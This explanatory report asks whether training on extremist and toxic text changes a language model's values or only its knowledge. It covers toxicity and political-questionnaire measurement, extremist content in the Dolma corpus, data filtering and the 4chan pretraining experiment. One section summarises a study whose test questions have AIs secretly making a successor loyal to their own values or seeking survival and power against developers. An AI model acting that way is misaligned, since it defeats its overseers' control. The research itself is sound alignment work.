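# Whether exposure to extremist and toxic material changes an AI system's values or only informs it

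## The difference between knowing extremist material and endorsing it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text that include extremist propaganda and abuse. They also process such material when in use, for instance when a company uses one to screen posts for hate speech. Researchers disagree about whether this exposure only adds to what a model knows about the material or also shifts its answers and decisions towards what the material advocates.

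People can also know extremist material without endorsing it. A historian of fascism can recite a manifesto, trace its arguments to their origins and guess how its author would have answered an objection. A recruit may know the text less well, but believes it and acts on it. The historian's reading is instrumental exposure, meaning contact with the material for a purpose such as research, detection or moderation, without a change in the reader's values. The distinction is less clear in practice, since content moderators may come to believe what they review. A language model that produces the manifesto on request has shown part of the historian's skill, but this does not establish whether it has anything like the recruit's conviction, because both the historian and the recruit could have complied with the request.

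### How text reaches a model

A language model is a function that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), the philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of "The cat sat on the", after which a model assigns some probability to "mat" and some to "banana". In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers feed the model the beginnings of existing documents and adjust its weights, the numbers that make up the network, to make the real continuation more probable.

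Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given half a racist pamphlet, it will tend to write a second half in the same spirit, for the same reason that it would complete half a recipe. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that a model predicting the next post in a forum thread has to simulate the people in it, including their goals and ways of talking. On that account, every capable base model will have a good model of extremists as a by-product of learning to predict text well.

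Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers give the model dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, and adjust the weights so that the replies they prefer become more likely. Fine-tuning means further training an existing model on a small, chosen dataset. Developers do it during post-training, and customers and researchers can do it later.

Text that a model reads while answering does not change its weights. This text, called the context, includes the user's question, the operator's instructions, and any documents that the system has retrieved from the web or a database. It changes only the activations, the temporary patterns of activity inside the network, which vanish when the work is done. The context does affect the model's behavior while it lasts, since a model can pick up a new task from a few examples there. Goldstein and Levinstein compare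 weights and activations to an old distinction in philosophy between the beliefs a person holds in the background and those the person is thinking about now. A chatbot that argues a pamphlet's case for an hour may therefore be exactly the same model in the next conversation. The effect would carry over only if the weights changed or somebody put the text back in the context.

### Four things that can follow from one pamphlet

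Suppose a model has read a pamphlet whose author claims that a religious minority secretly controls the country's banks, and demands that the state expel its members. One or more of several things may follow.

A model that knows an extremist pamphlet can summarise it, spot a disguised quotation from it in a forum post, and identify the older conspiracy theories its author borrowed. A moderation tool needs these abilities.

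A model can also endorse extremist material by believing its factual claims. For example, a model might be trained on a pamphlet that falsely claims a minority owns the banks and calls for the minority's expulsion. If a user who has never heard of the pamphlet asks who owns the largest bank and the model names the minority, it is treating the claim as true. The model could repeat this falsehood without being hostile to the minority, and could still object to the expulsion.

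A model's restraint has weakened if, after exposure to extremist material, it complies with requests it used to refuse. For example, after reading an extremist pamphlet, it might write a recruiting leaflet for the pamphlet's movement that it would have declined to write before. This is dangerous, but it does not show that the model favours the movement. The same model might just as readily write a leaflet for the other side, or explain how to pick a lock.

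A model could also adopt the pamphlet's values. If a landlord asked it to rank applicants for a flat, it might put those with names common among the minority at the bottom without being told to. If a user asked for ways to reduce a budget deficit, it might bring up expelling the minority.

These outcomes call for different remedies. Accurate information might correct the false belief about the banks but would do little to change the landlord's ranking. Removing knowledge of extremist material would ruin the moderation tool.

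### Why a toxicity score cannot tell them apart

A common shortcut is to run a model's output through a toxicity classifier, a program that rates how rude or hateful a text is. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) tested five early models this way with Perspective API, a widely used classifier. Perspective defines toxicity as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is likely to make people leave a discussion, which is closer to measuring rudeness than belief. An extremist pamphlet in calm, footnoted prose could score low, while a victim's account that quotes the abuse could score high. The paper also cites evidence that such classifiers overrate the toxicity of text in African American English and of sentences that only mention a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man", partly because they rely on individual words.

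A single offensive answer is also poor evidence that a model endorses what it wrote. Gehman and colleagues took about 100,000 sentence openings from the web and had language models write 25 short continuations of each. GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation for about half of the harmless openings and 87% of the toxic ones. Some of the harmless openings that led all five models to produce toxic text contained an opening quotation mark or broke off in a phrase such as "full of". These were base models, long since superseded, and they were completing sentences. One toxic completion in 25 is equally consistent with a model that knows how abusive people write and a model with a lasting lean towards abuse.

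### Political questionnaires

Questionnaires seem more promising because they ask about opinions directly, but results from the most common one, the Political Compass Test, change with factors unrelated to politics. The test has 62 statements, each with four options from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and places the respondent on an economic axis and a social axis, each running from −10 to +10. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that models gave substantively different answers when they weren't forced to pick an option. Their answers also changed with the method of forcing, with paraphrases of the statements, and when the models could reply in their own words.

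In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in 14 languages, under 300 combinations of wording, answer format and similar details. They found that language alone often shifted a model's position by 0.5 to 0.8 points. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that official translations of a questionnaire are not necessarily equivalent, so the test itself may account for part of the shift. Debevc and colleagues also reconstructed the test's hidden scoring rule and found that one of the 62 statements, about free markets and monopolies, had no effect on the score. A more serious problem is that, under their design, random answers average out at the centre. The smallest model scored there, and its individual answers pointed left and right about equally often, so its apparent moderation probably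 didn't reflect any political position.

Giving a model a role to play also changes its score. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, had seven models take the Political Compass Test while playing 200,000 invented people, and the answers of the largest models spread over as much as 49% of the compass. They conclude that a score describes an interaction better than a fixed property of the model. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) goes further and questions the validity of tests that treat models like human respondents.

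The test is poor, but it does detect something real. In the larger models Debevc and colleagues tested, the familiar libertarian-left lean appeared in responses to individual statements. When they told the largest model in Google's open Gemma family to answer as a centrist, the share of strong answers on the economic axis fell from 61% to 21%, but the share pointing left fell only from 71% to 64%. The role made the answers milder without changing most of their direction. Comparing answers this way, across many wordings and roles, is much more informative than plotting a model as a single point on a chart.

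### A working standard for value adoption

Researchers have no agreed test for when a model has adopted a value. The following sections use a standard devised for this report, and other writers would draw the line elsewhere. Under this standard, a change counts as value adoption when it meets four conditions.

- **It persists when the material is absent.** If the model favours expulsion only while the pamphlet is in its context, the pamphlet is doing the work.
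- **It spreads to topics that the material did not cover.** A model that has memorised the pamphlet's lines will repeat them about banks. A model that has taken on its outlook should also answer differently about, say, school admissions.
- **It holds under challenge and changes of role.** The user argues back, or asks the model to answer as a nurse or a judge, and the lean survives.
- **It shows in choices as well as descriptions.** Reporting what the pamphlet's author would say about an applicant is a description. Ranking the applicant last, unasked, is a choice.

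*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* offers a precedent from work on belief. Under its criteria, an internal state counts as a belief only if it is mostly accurate, coheres with the system's other beliefs, occurs across domains and guides what the system does. The last two requirements correspond closely to spread and choice. Accuracy has no counterpart here, because a preference for expelling people can't be checked against a simple fact.

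The standard is strict, and all four conditions are matters of degree. Many people would fail the third if it required perfect steadiness. A model can also be unsafe without coming close to adopting extremist values, because weakened restraint alone is enough for it to write the recruiting leaflet.

### Whether models have values at all

All this assumes that a model can have values. In one philosophical tradition, that depends on behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes the dispositional view, on which believing or desiring something means having a suitable set of dispositions across actual and possible circumstances. For the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, wanting an outcome means being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. This definition doesn't require feelings or a brain, only a stable pattern of choice. On a related view, interpretationism, a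 system has beliefs and desires whenever ascribing them is the best way to explain what it does.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned this idea into an experiment. They gave models 500 cases in each of three settings: patients who might need a test for kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and social science experiments whose results the model had to forecast. For every case they asked for 16 outputs, some of them probabilities and others decisions or bets. Their statistical model supposes that one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16. It stands for the model's degree of belief, and for a yes-or-no decision a it enters like this:

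logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β · logit(z)

Logit means the logarithm of the odds, and α and β are constants for each question. Under the formula, the odds of acting move steadily in one direction as belief rises. If a model's answers were inconsistent, no single z could reproduce them. For the most capable models, a z inferred from some of the answers ranked the others correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models did much worse.

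That is decent evidence that it is useful to describe strong models as having beliefs. It is weaker evidence about values, because the questions were factual and the experimenters set the payoffs for the bets. But the method could also be applied to values. Researchers could infer a single attitude towards the minority from half of a model's decisions and check whether it predicts the other half.

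Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious threat to this way of thinking. If a small change of wording produces very different behaviour, it is hard to say what the model is aiming at. They sketch two replies without settling on either. Each conversation may create a separate agent with its own desires, or one steady goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain the varied behaviour. Which reply is right matters for judging the effects of exposure. If the goal is to please, a model that echoes an extremist user has adopted nothing from that user, and would echo an anti-extremist just as readily.

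Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) take the rival view in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They describe a chatbot as a simulator that plays characters and has no voice of its own, so that it is "role-play all the way down". They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot need not have picked one. It gives answers that fit its earlier ones, and if the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that fits equally well. They argue that a chatbot's character works the same way, with a range of possible speakers that narrows as the conversation goes on. On this view, users who coax abuse out of a chatbot have learned that the model can play a nasty character, which is unsurprising given its training data, but they have not uncovered an agent with an agenda.

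The argument concerns base models. Shanahan and colleagues say it is unclear how fine-tuning affects the metaphor, and that the distinction between simulator and character may start to break down. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) explains that the denial of literal belief was a point about the proper use of the word "belief", not a metaphysical claim. On this account, the word fits better as a system gains vision, the ability to fetch web pages or run code, and eventually a body. Many current models routinely process images and use such tools, so the case for withholding the word is weaker than it was in 2023.

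Several writers ascribe values to the character a language model plays rather than to the underlying network. Marks and colleagues think it fraught to ascribe goals or values to a language model but sensible to ascribe them to the Assistant, much as one does with a person in a story. They are unsure whether the network behind the Assistant also has some agency of its own. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue that it is plausible to treat such characters as real minds, because nobody can predict a conversation efficiently without ascribing beliefs and desires to them. They are answering the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who considers the lasting companion in a chat an illusion because different computers in different cities may process successive replies. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*,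 ascribes only "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", and he ascribes them to the thread of a conversation.

The two camps disagree less about exposure than they seem to. On the dispositional view, a model whose choices favor the pamphlet's positions across topics and roles has adopted the pamphlet's values, and there is nothing more to discover. On the role-play view, training has made one sort of character more likely to appear, and a different prompt may bring out another. The views come closest to making different predictions on the third condition of the working standard, steadiness under changes of role. Neither view is very reassuring about harm, since, as Shanahan and colleagues observe, an agent with access to email or a bank account can do real damage while only playing a part.

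The character view also predicts which texts should change the Assistant's behaviour. Marks and colleagues hold that training shifts the Assistant according to what each example implies about the sort of character who would give that reply. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. The model saw no demonstrations of Pangolin doing so, but it answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin. The description alone changed the model's behaviour because it was about the character the model then had to play. By this reasoning, pretraining on an extremist pamphlet about bankers should mostly add knowledge, since the pamphlet isn't about AI assistants, but training the Assistant to speak in the pamphleteer's voice should change its character much more.

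## Extremist text in training data and what filtering changes

An extremist text can shape a model during pretraining only if it is in the training data, which many developers don't publish. Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), in *Beyond the pale*, therefore searched Dolma, an open collection of about 3 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) of English text used to train a family of models called OLMo. Dolma isn't a perfect stand-in for commercial training data, but most of it comes from standard web collections, and most general-purpose models were probably trained on the same documents.

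### How much extremist text a large corpus contains

Nikolaev and Mattheis drew a random sample of 200,000 documents and tried three definitions of extremism. The British government's definition covers promoting an ideology of violence, hatred or intolerance to destroy other people's rights, overturn liberal democracy, or make it easier for others to do either. The researcher J. M. Berger defines extremism as the belief that one's own group can't succeed without hostile action against another group. The terrorism scholar Alex Schmid lists traits such as fanaticism, intolerance and a willingness to use any means.

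Four language models labelled each document yes or no under each definition, and then under all three combined. The combined definition should catch more than any single one, but Meta's Llama 3.3 flagged 1,356 documents under Berger's definition alone and 1,262 under the combined one. Google's Gemma 4 was the most cautious, flagging 195 documents under the British definition. A second model, GPT-4o mini, confirmed 150 of them. Mattheis, who specialises in extremist speech, then closely read 30 of the confirmed texts, ten for each definition.

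Ten of the 30 were extremist. Nine were right-wing, including two that openly called for violence, and one was left-wing. Six more were hate speech without an extremist narrative, and four were news reports. Another four came from political disputes outside Europe and North America, and Mattheis couldn't classify them without more context. Most of the rest were violent or fiercely partisan.

None of the 30 confirmed texts contained a jihadist narrative. Nikolaev and Mattheis suggest that online platforms remove jihadist material more thoroughly because official lists of banned organisations focus on jihadist groups. They may be right, but 30 texts are too few to show it. Even if one confirmed text in 20 were jihadist, a sample of 30 would contain none about a fifth of the time.

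The 150 documents that both models accepted under the British definition are 0.075% of the sample. Mattheis judged five of the ten texts from that group extremist, which halves the figure to 0.0375%, or about one document in 2,700. Dolma has roughly 5 billion documents apart from computer code, 25,000 times as many as the sample, so the whole corpus would contain about 1.9 million extremist documents. The same arithmetic gives different totals for the other definitions:

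| Definition | Confirmed in the sample | Extremist, of ten read | Extremist or hate speech, of ten read | Extremist documents in Dolma | With hate speech added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British government | 150 | 5 | 5 | 1.9 million | 1.9 million |
| Berger | 176 | 2 | 6 | 0.9 million | 2.6 million |
| Schmid | 157 | 3 | 5 | 1.2 million | 2.0 million |

Nikolaev and Mattheis estimate that their sample contains about 100 extremist documents, counting hate speech, which scales up to 2.5 million. They call this a lower bound because they could not practically check the documents that the screening models did not flag, and some of those must be extremist too. That is a good reason to think the true number is higher, but the estimate could also be too high, because it depends on one person's reading of very few texts. Five matches in ten texts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from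 about 19% to 81%, which would put the total for the British definition between 0.7 and 3 million. Their more careful claim, which allows for a tenfold overcount and still leaves hundreds of thousands of documents, is fairly safe.

These documents are a tiny share of the corpus, but they would take a person a long time to read. A historian who read 20 a day for 50 years would finish about 365,000.

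### How filters choose what to remove

The simplest filter drops whole websites. It would have missed most of the extremist and hateful texts that Nikolaev and Mattheis found, because each came from a different site, and many were comments on message boards or general information sites. A filter therefore has to check the text itself.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built such a filter to keep models ignorant of biology that might help someone make a weapon. The filter first searches each document for words on a blocklist. Any document with at least two of them goes to a classifier, which estimates the probability that the text contains the unwanted material, and the filter removes documents that score above a chosen threshold. In a late stage of training on higher-quality text, the blocklist alone would have removed 9.36% of documents. Adding the classifier reduced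 that to 4.96%, because it classified nearly half of the flagged documents as harmless.

Extremism is harder to filter than virology. A news report on a massacre and an essay arguing against the movement behind it can contain the same names and slogans as the movement's own leaflets, so a blocklist can't separate them. Language models do better but still make mistakes. Two models accepted as extremist both a news article about a violent group and a piece arguing against extremism, which were among the ten texts Mattheis read for the British definition. The screening models had instructions to ignore a document's source and author, which a human reader would probably check first.

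Extremist documents are also so rare that a filter with a small error rate can discard far more harmless documents than extremist ones. At a rate of one extremist document in 2,700, a filter that caught all of them and wrongly flagged only 1% of everything else would discard about 27 harmless documents for each extremist one. Many of those would probably be journalism, history and counter-speech, since these most resemble extremist text.

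Filtering individual tokens is more precise than filtering whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, point out that an early model, GPT-2, picked up some French from scattered phrases in English documents. To prevent this, a document filter would have to throw out a great deal of English. Their filter instead marks the unwanted tokens inside each document and applies either loss masking or removal. Under loss masking, the model still reads the marked tokens but isn't trained to predict them. Removal replaces them with a blank marker, so the model never sees them.

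Rathi and Radford tested this by trying to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as poorly as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Document filtering had a weaker effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing power.

Loss masking seems the better fit for journalism. The model could read a quoted slogan without learning to produce it, and still learn from the reporter's explanation of it. But the medical result may not carry over, because medical passages are mostly recognisable by their vocabulary and immediate surroundings, whereas the same sentence can be propaganda in a leaflet and evidence in a court report.

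### What a filtered model no longer knows

Filtering toxic text out of training data can make a model worse at recognising it. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on text selected in different ways, by age, source, quality or toxicity. Most of the toxicity filters removed documents based on scores from the Perspective classifier. The strictest of these removed about 40% of the documents in one corpus, the Pile. The resulting model's combined score for toxic output fell by 31%. But after further training on datasets of hateful and offensive posts, it was 2.7% worse at recognising such posts than a model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

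The loss is small, and these models are tiny by current standards, but the pattern was consistent. The models that recognised toxicity best were trained on another corpus with the *least* toxic 8% removed, which also raised their toxic-output score by about 16%. Longpre and colleagues therefore advised developers who want to detect toxicity to keep more toxic text in the training data.

The strictest toxicity filter also reduced toxic output much less when the prompt was already toxic. On harmless sentence openings from the RealToxicityPrompts collection, the score for toxic continuations fell from 44 to 31, a drop of nearly a third. On toxic openings, it fell from 89 to 79. Although its training data contained far less abuse, the filtered model could still continue a toxic prompt in the same tone.

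O'Brien and colleagues found the same split between what a model has learned and what it can do with a text in its context. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filter. On a test that required judging each possible answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance on the dangerous biology, and they showed no clear loss of general ability. They also resisted learning the material through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had survived.

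Then they gave the models an open-book exam of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each with the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. The filtered models did well, using facts they had never learned once those facts were supplied. Similarly, a model that had never read an extremist pamphlet could probably summarise one that a search tool fetched, or adapt it into a leaflet on request.

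This evidence doesn't settle how filtering affects values. O'Brien and colleagues are cautious about this, partly because they tested models that other researchers had trained on text filtered for toxicity, and those models didn't consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suspect that facts are easy to filter because they are precise and occur in few documents, while a propensity such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests needs no precise knowledge. A model can pick up hostility to a minority without reading a particular manifesto, from jokes, court records, novels and comment threads, most of which a filter for extremism wouldn't remove.

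Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions while answering others. The model that had never seen medical tokens refused about twice as often as the unfiltered one. They think this was easy for the filtered model because it only had to detect unfamiliar words. Toxic text is mostly made of ordinary words, so a model can't recognise it that way.

Tests also reveal missing knowledge more clearly than missing values. A model that never saw a fact in training can only guess, so its score falls to chance, but no equivalent score shows that a model lacks a value. If a landlord asks for a ranking of applicants, a model that has never read a racist pamphlet still has to put somebody last, and it will draw on whatever else it has learned. Researchers therefore have to measure a model's choices to find out how removing a kind of text affects its dispositions.

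### Stories about AI and the behaviour of AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether training a model on text about AIs that deceive or rebel makes it behave more like them. Such text is common on the web, both in fiction and in technical writing about safety.

The researchers wrote 4,174 test questions with the help of Claude Opus 4.5. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one of them misaligned, which here means that it serves the AI's survival or power against its developers' wishes. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can either give the successor the values its developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The model answers as an AI assistant.

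Tice and colleagues then trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, a blocklist removed about 9% of the pretraining documents, taking out most discussion of AI along with text about villains such as the computer HAL 9000. The third and fourth were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic news stories, research papers, textbook chapters and science fiction, which made up about 1% of the total and showed AIs in situations like those in the test. The AIs took the misaligned action in the third model's documents and the aligned action in the fourth's. The researchers generated these documents for only 2,671 of the questions, leaving out the other 1,503 to see whether any effect would spread to them.

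| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The alignment documents had by far the largest effect, which carried over to situations they hadn't covered. Filtering also helped, but much less. A model trained on little text about AI still chose the misaligned action 31% of the time, perhaps because it had no examples to follow. Many of the alignment documents described an AI that considered the misaligned action, rejected it, and explained why.

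The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Each question had two options and was tested in both answer orders, so a model choosing at random would score 50%. The first model's 45% shows only a slight lean towards good behaviour, and the third model's 51% is close to chance. The extra stories of misaligned AIs may have erased a weak preference for good behaviour without creating the opposite one, and they had no effect on the held-back questions. The gap between the first two models is the best evidence that ordinary web text about AI does damage.

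All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse replies. The models still differed afterwards. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one with added alignment documents.

Oddly, the model trained with added misalignment documents ended up less misaligned than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target, which other researchers have also reported for toxic text. Timing seems to matter, because when they added the misalignment documents late in training, some versions stayed worse after post-training. Adding alignment documents only at the very end was nearly as effective as adding them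 throughout, but lowered scores on general ability tests by two to four percentage points.

These are small models answering hypothetical questions, and each version was trained only once. The post-training did not include reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers and is now used heavily by leading developers. Claude also wrote the held-back questions in the same two-option format as the others, so they are a fairly easy test of whether the effect spreads. Even so, memorised answers do not easily explain the difference between 34% and 9% after identical post-training.

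Text about AI probably has so much influence because it describes the character the model will later play, as the statements about Pangolin did. A story about an AI refusing to deceive its developers is direct evidence of what an AI assistant would do, while a pamphlet about bankers is evidence only about the people who write such pamphlets. The results from Tice and colleagues fit this explanation but don't test it, because the study didn't compare text about AI with text about people.

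### Documents about animals as a second test

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, came closer to a direct comparison. They tried to teach a model compassion for animals, a value that ordinary assistant training largely ignores, which makes any change easier to see. They used a language model to write two sets of 5,400 documents. One set described institutions that got better results by considering animal welfare, and never mentioned AI. The other claimed that researchers had found that helpful, harmless and honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for non-human beings. They then trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each set. The copy trained on the documents about compassionate AIs gave noticeably more compassionate answers on a 26-question test than the other copy, as the explanation from character predicts.

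Brazilek and Tidmarsh also compared training on documents with direct instruction. A model trained on about 2,500 documents scored 76.8%, while one trained on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers scored 40.4%. The comparison was uneven, since the first model learned from about 5.1 million relevant tokens and the second from only 0.2 million. The grader was also the same Google model that had written the documents, so it may have favoured their style. When other companies' models wrote the documents, the scores were about nine points lower.

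Models trained on documents about animals also became more compassionate towards people, whom the documents never mentioned, and this effect remained after later training on ordinary instructions. A control model trained on documents about urban density showed no comparable gain. This pattern looks more like a change of outlook than a memorised position on farming.

The compassion for animals held up less well. After training on 2,500 ordinary examples unrelated to animals, the document-trained model's score fell from 76.8% to 47.9%, compared with 41.7% for the other model. After 5,000 examples, both scored about 52%. This conflicts with the lasting effect that Tice and colleagues found. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training explains the difference, since they added their documents to a model that was already an assistant. But ordinary training also wore away the effect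 in their other experiment, which began from a base model. The amount of added text seems at least as likely an explanation, since Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens, roughly a thousand times as many as Brazilek and Tidmarsh.

Together, the two studies suggest that pretraining-style text does more than supply facts. Documents can shift what a model chooses, at least when there are many of them, they agree with each other and they describe AI systems. The extremist text in Dolma differs on all three counts. It makes up about one document in 2,700, its writers hate different groups for different reasons, and they write mostly about people.

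Brazilek and Tidmarsh's documents treated concern for animals as something competent institutions take for granted, without ever telling the reader to care about animals. Mattheis found one text in Dolma that similarly presented extreme ideas as normal, and noted that people often write such texts to avoid breaking rules. If values spread best when a text takes them for granted, a filter that catches open hatred will miss some of the most influential text.

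### The censorship objection

Filters that remove extremist text can also remove politically unwelcome text. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that the methods for making models safe work equally well no matter who decides what counts as harmful. Their main example is China, where rules require AI output to reflect "socialist core values". According to press reports they cite, Chinese companies use keyword lists to filter politically unwelcome material from training data, much as other developers filter pornography. The Communist Party's newspaper has also built a "mainstream values corpus" for training models. Chinese censorship also affects Western chatbots, which withhold some information when users write in simplified Chinese because the Chinese text available for training has already been censored.

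Filtering data before training is an expensive form of censorship because it requires training a new model. It is also the most thorough form, because users can sometimes trick a model into revealing what it was trained to withhold, but they can't make it recall text that was never in its training data.

Nikolaev and Mattheis think free speech is not the main issue in filtering, because leaving a text out of a training set doesn't stop anyone from posting it. That argument holds for the people who wrote the texts, but it is weaker for readers, who increasingly get their information from chatbots and would not know what was missing. The choice of definition also matters to readers, because the three definitions in the Dolma study, one of which came from a government, flagged different sets of documents.

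Ball and Hackemann oppose removing all restrictions on models, since unrestricted models can help terrorists and have been implicated in suicides. The argument they reject is that developers shouldn't restrict models because Microsoft doesn't check what people write in Word. They want independent auditors to see how developers train their models, public tests that reveal what a model suppresses, and enough competing models that no single company or state controls what people can learn. They also report the counter-argument that the danger of such control is overstated, because a government that wants to censor can ban foreign models anyway, and because courts in democracies protect free expression. Courts can offer that protection only where they are independent, and in the United States the constitution may even protect a company that slants its own model.

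Audits seem the most useful of these proposals, but they are hard to reconcile with the reasons for filtering. O'Brien and colleagues complained in 2025 that none of the leading developers who mentioned filtering had said precisely what they removed or how. They published their own code and models but withheld the documents their filter had caught, out of caution about their contents.

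## What happens when toxic text is added to pretraining

Developers filter toxic text out of training data because they expect the model to write less of it as a result. This is reasonable for a model straight out of pretraining, but most people use models that have also been through post-training. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore studied the two stages together in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They added toxic text to pretraining, which made the models' output more toxic at first but easier to detoxify afterwards.

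### The 4chan experiment

Li and colleagues trained several versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They trained every version on the same amount of C4, a collection of web pages filtered to remove most toxic text, and added different amounts of text from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, an anonymous forum notorious for racist abuse. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, which increased the total training data from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. Because the amount of clean text stayed the same, no version could do worse simply because it was trained on less of it. They trained each version twice, with different random seeds.

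These doses are much larger than the roughly one extremist document in 2,700 that the Dolma study suggests for an ordinary corpus. The idea came from evidence that post-training bypasses the mechanisms that produce toxic text without erasing them. Li and colleagues reasoned that if the mechanisms survive anyway, it might help for the model to have a clearer representation of toxicity.

### Why a rare concept may be hard to isolate

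A model's activations at any moment are a list of numbers, which you can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. Concepts often correspond to directions in this space, so moving the point in a particular direction makes the text more formal, for example, or more toxic. A model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so some directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition.

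Li and colleagues suspected that a concept overlaps more with others if the model rarely meets it in training. A model trained on clean text might represent toxicity in almost the same direction as something harmless, such as slang. Anyone who suppressed the toxicity would then damage the model's grasp of slang too. They measured the overlap, which they call entanglement, like this:

E(i) = max |v_i · v_j|, taken over every other feature j

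Here v_i is a vector of length one in the direction of feature i, so the product is the cosine of the angle between two directions. A feature at right angles to all the others scores 0, and one along the same line as another scores 1. The formula ignores the sign because features with opposite directions are also entangled, so pushing one down pushes the other up.

Suppose a model has to fit three features into two dimensions. If they are evenly spaced, 120 degrees apart, each has an entanglement of 0.5. If two of them are instead 20 degrees apart, and the third is 80 degrees from one and 100 degrees from the other, the third feature's entanglement falls to 0.17 and that of the other two rises to 0.94. An engineer could then adjust the third feature with little effect on the others, but could hardly adjust either of those two without also changing the other.

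Li and colleagues tested the idea on a toy model that had to fit 12 features, each a repeating sequence of symbols, into four dimensions. When they made some of the sequences rare, those features became more entangled than the others. As they added more examples of the rare sequences, the entanglement fell towards the other features' average of about 0.8.

The researchers used probes on the language models instead of calculating entanglement directly. Probes are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations to see whether they encode a concept. Each probe read one of the model's 384 attention heads, components that carry information between words, and classified statements about minority groups from the ToxiGen dataset as toxic or harmless. On average, the probes were only about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the clean one.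 But the number of very accurate heads also grew, and those are the ones that matter for suppressing toxicity.

The probes show that the model separates toxic from harmless text more cleanly, but not that its direction for toxicity overlaps less with other concepts, since a probe can become more accurate for other reasons. The entanglement hypothesis plausibly explains the results that follow, but the direct evidence for it comes from the toy model.

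### Toxicity before and after treatment

Li and colleagues tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The simplest was an instruction to be respectful and unbiased. Another was steering, which changes a model's output by adding or subtracting a direction in its activations. They steered the 30 best attention heads at three strengths. They also tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely.

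They then had the models continue 3,000 ToxiGen prompts and scored the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100 with the Perspective classifier. The table also gives each model's loss on ordinary web text, where a higher loss means the model predicts the text less well.

| Treatment | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
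| Instruction to be respectful | 32.12 | 29.07 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan was clearly more toxic than the clean model. With any of the treatments it was less toxic, though by less than two points after supervised fine-tuning. On a second set of prompts, from RealToxicityPrompts, adding 4chan data raised the untreated score from 31.15 to 46.08 but lowered the score after DPO from 29.67 to 13.02.

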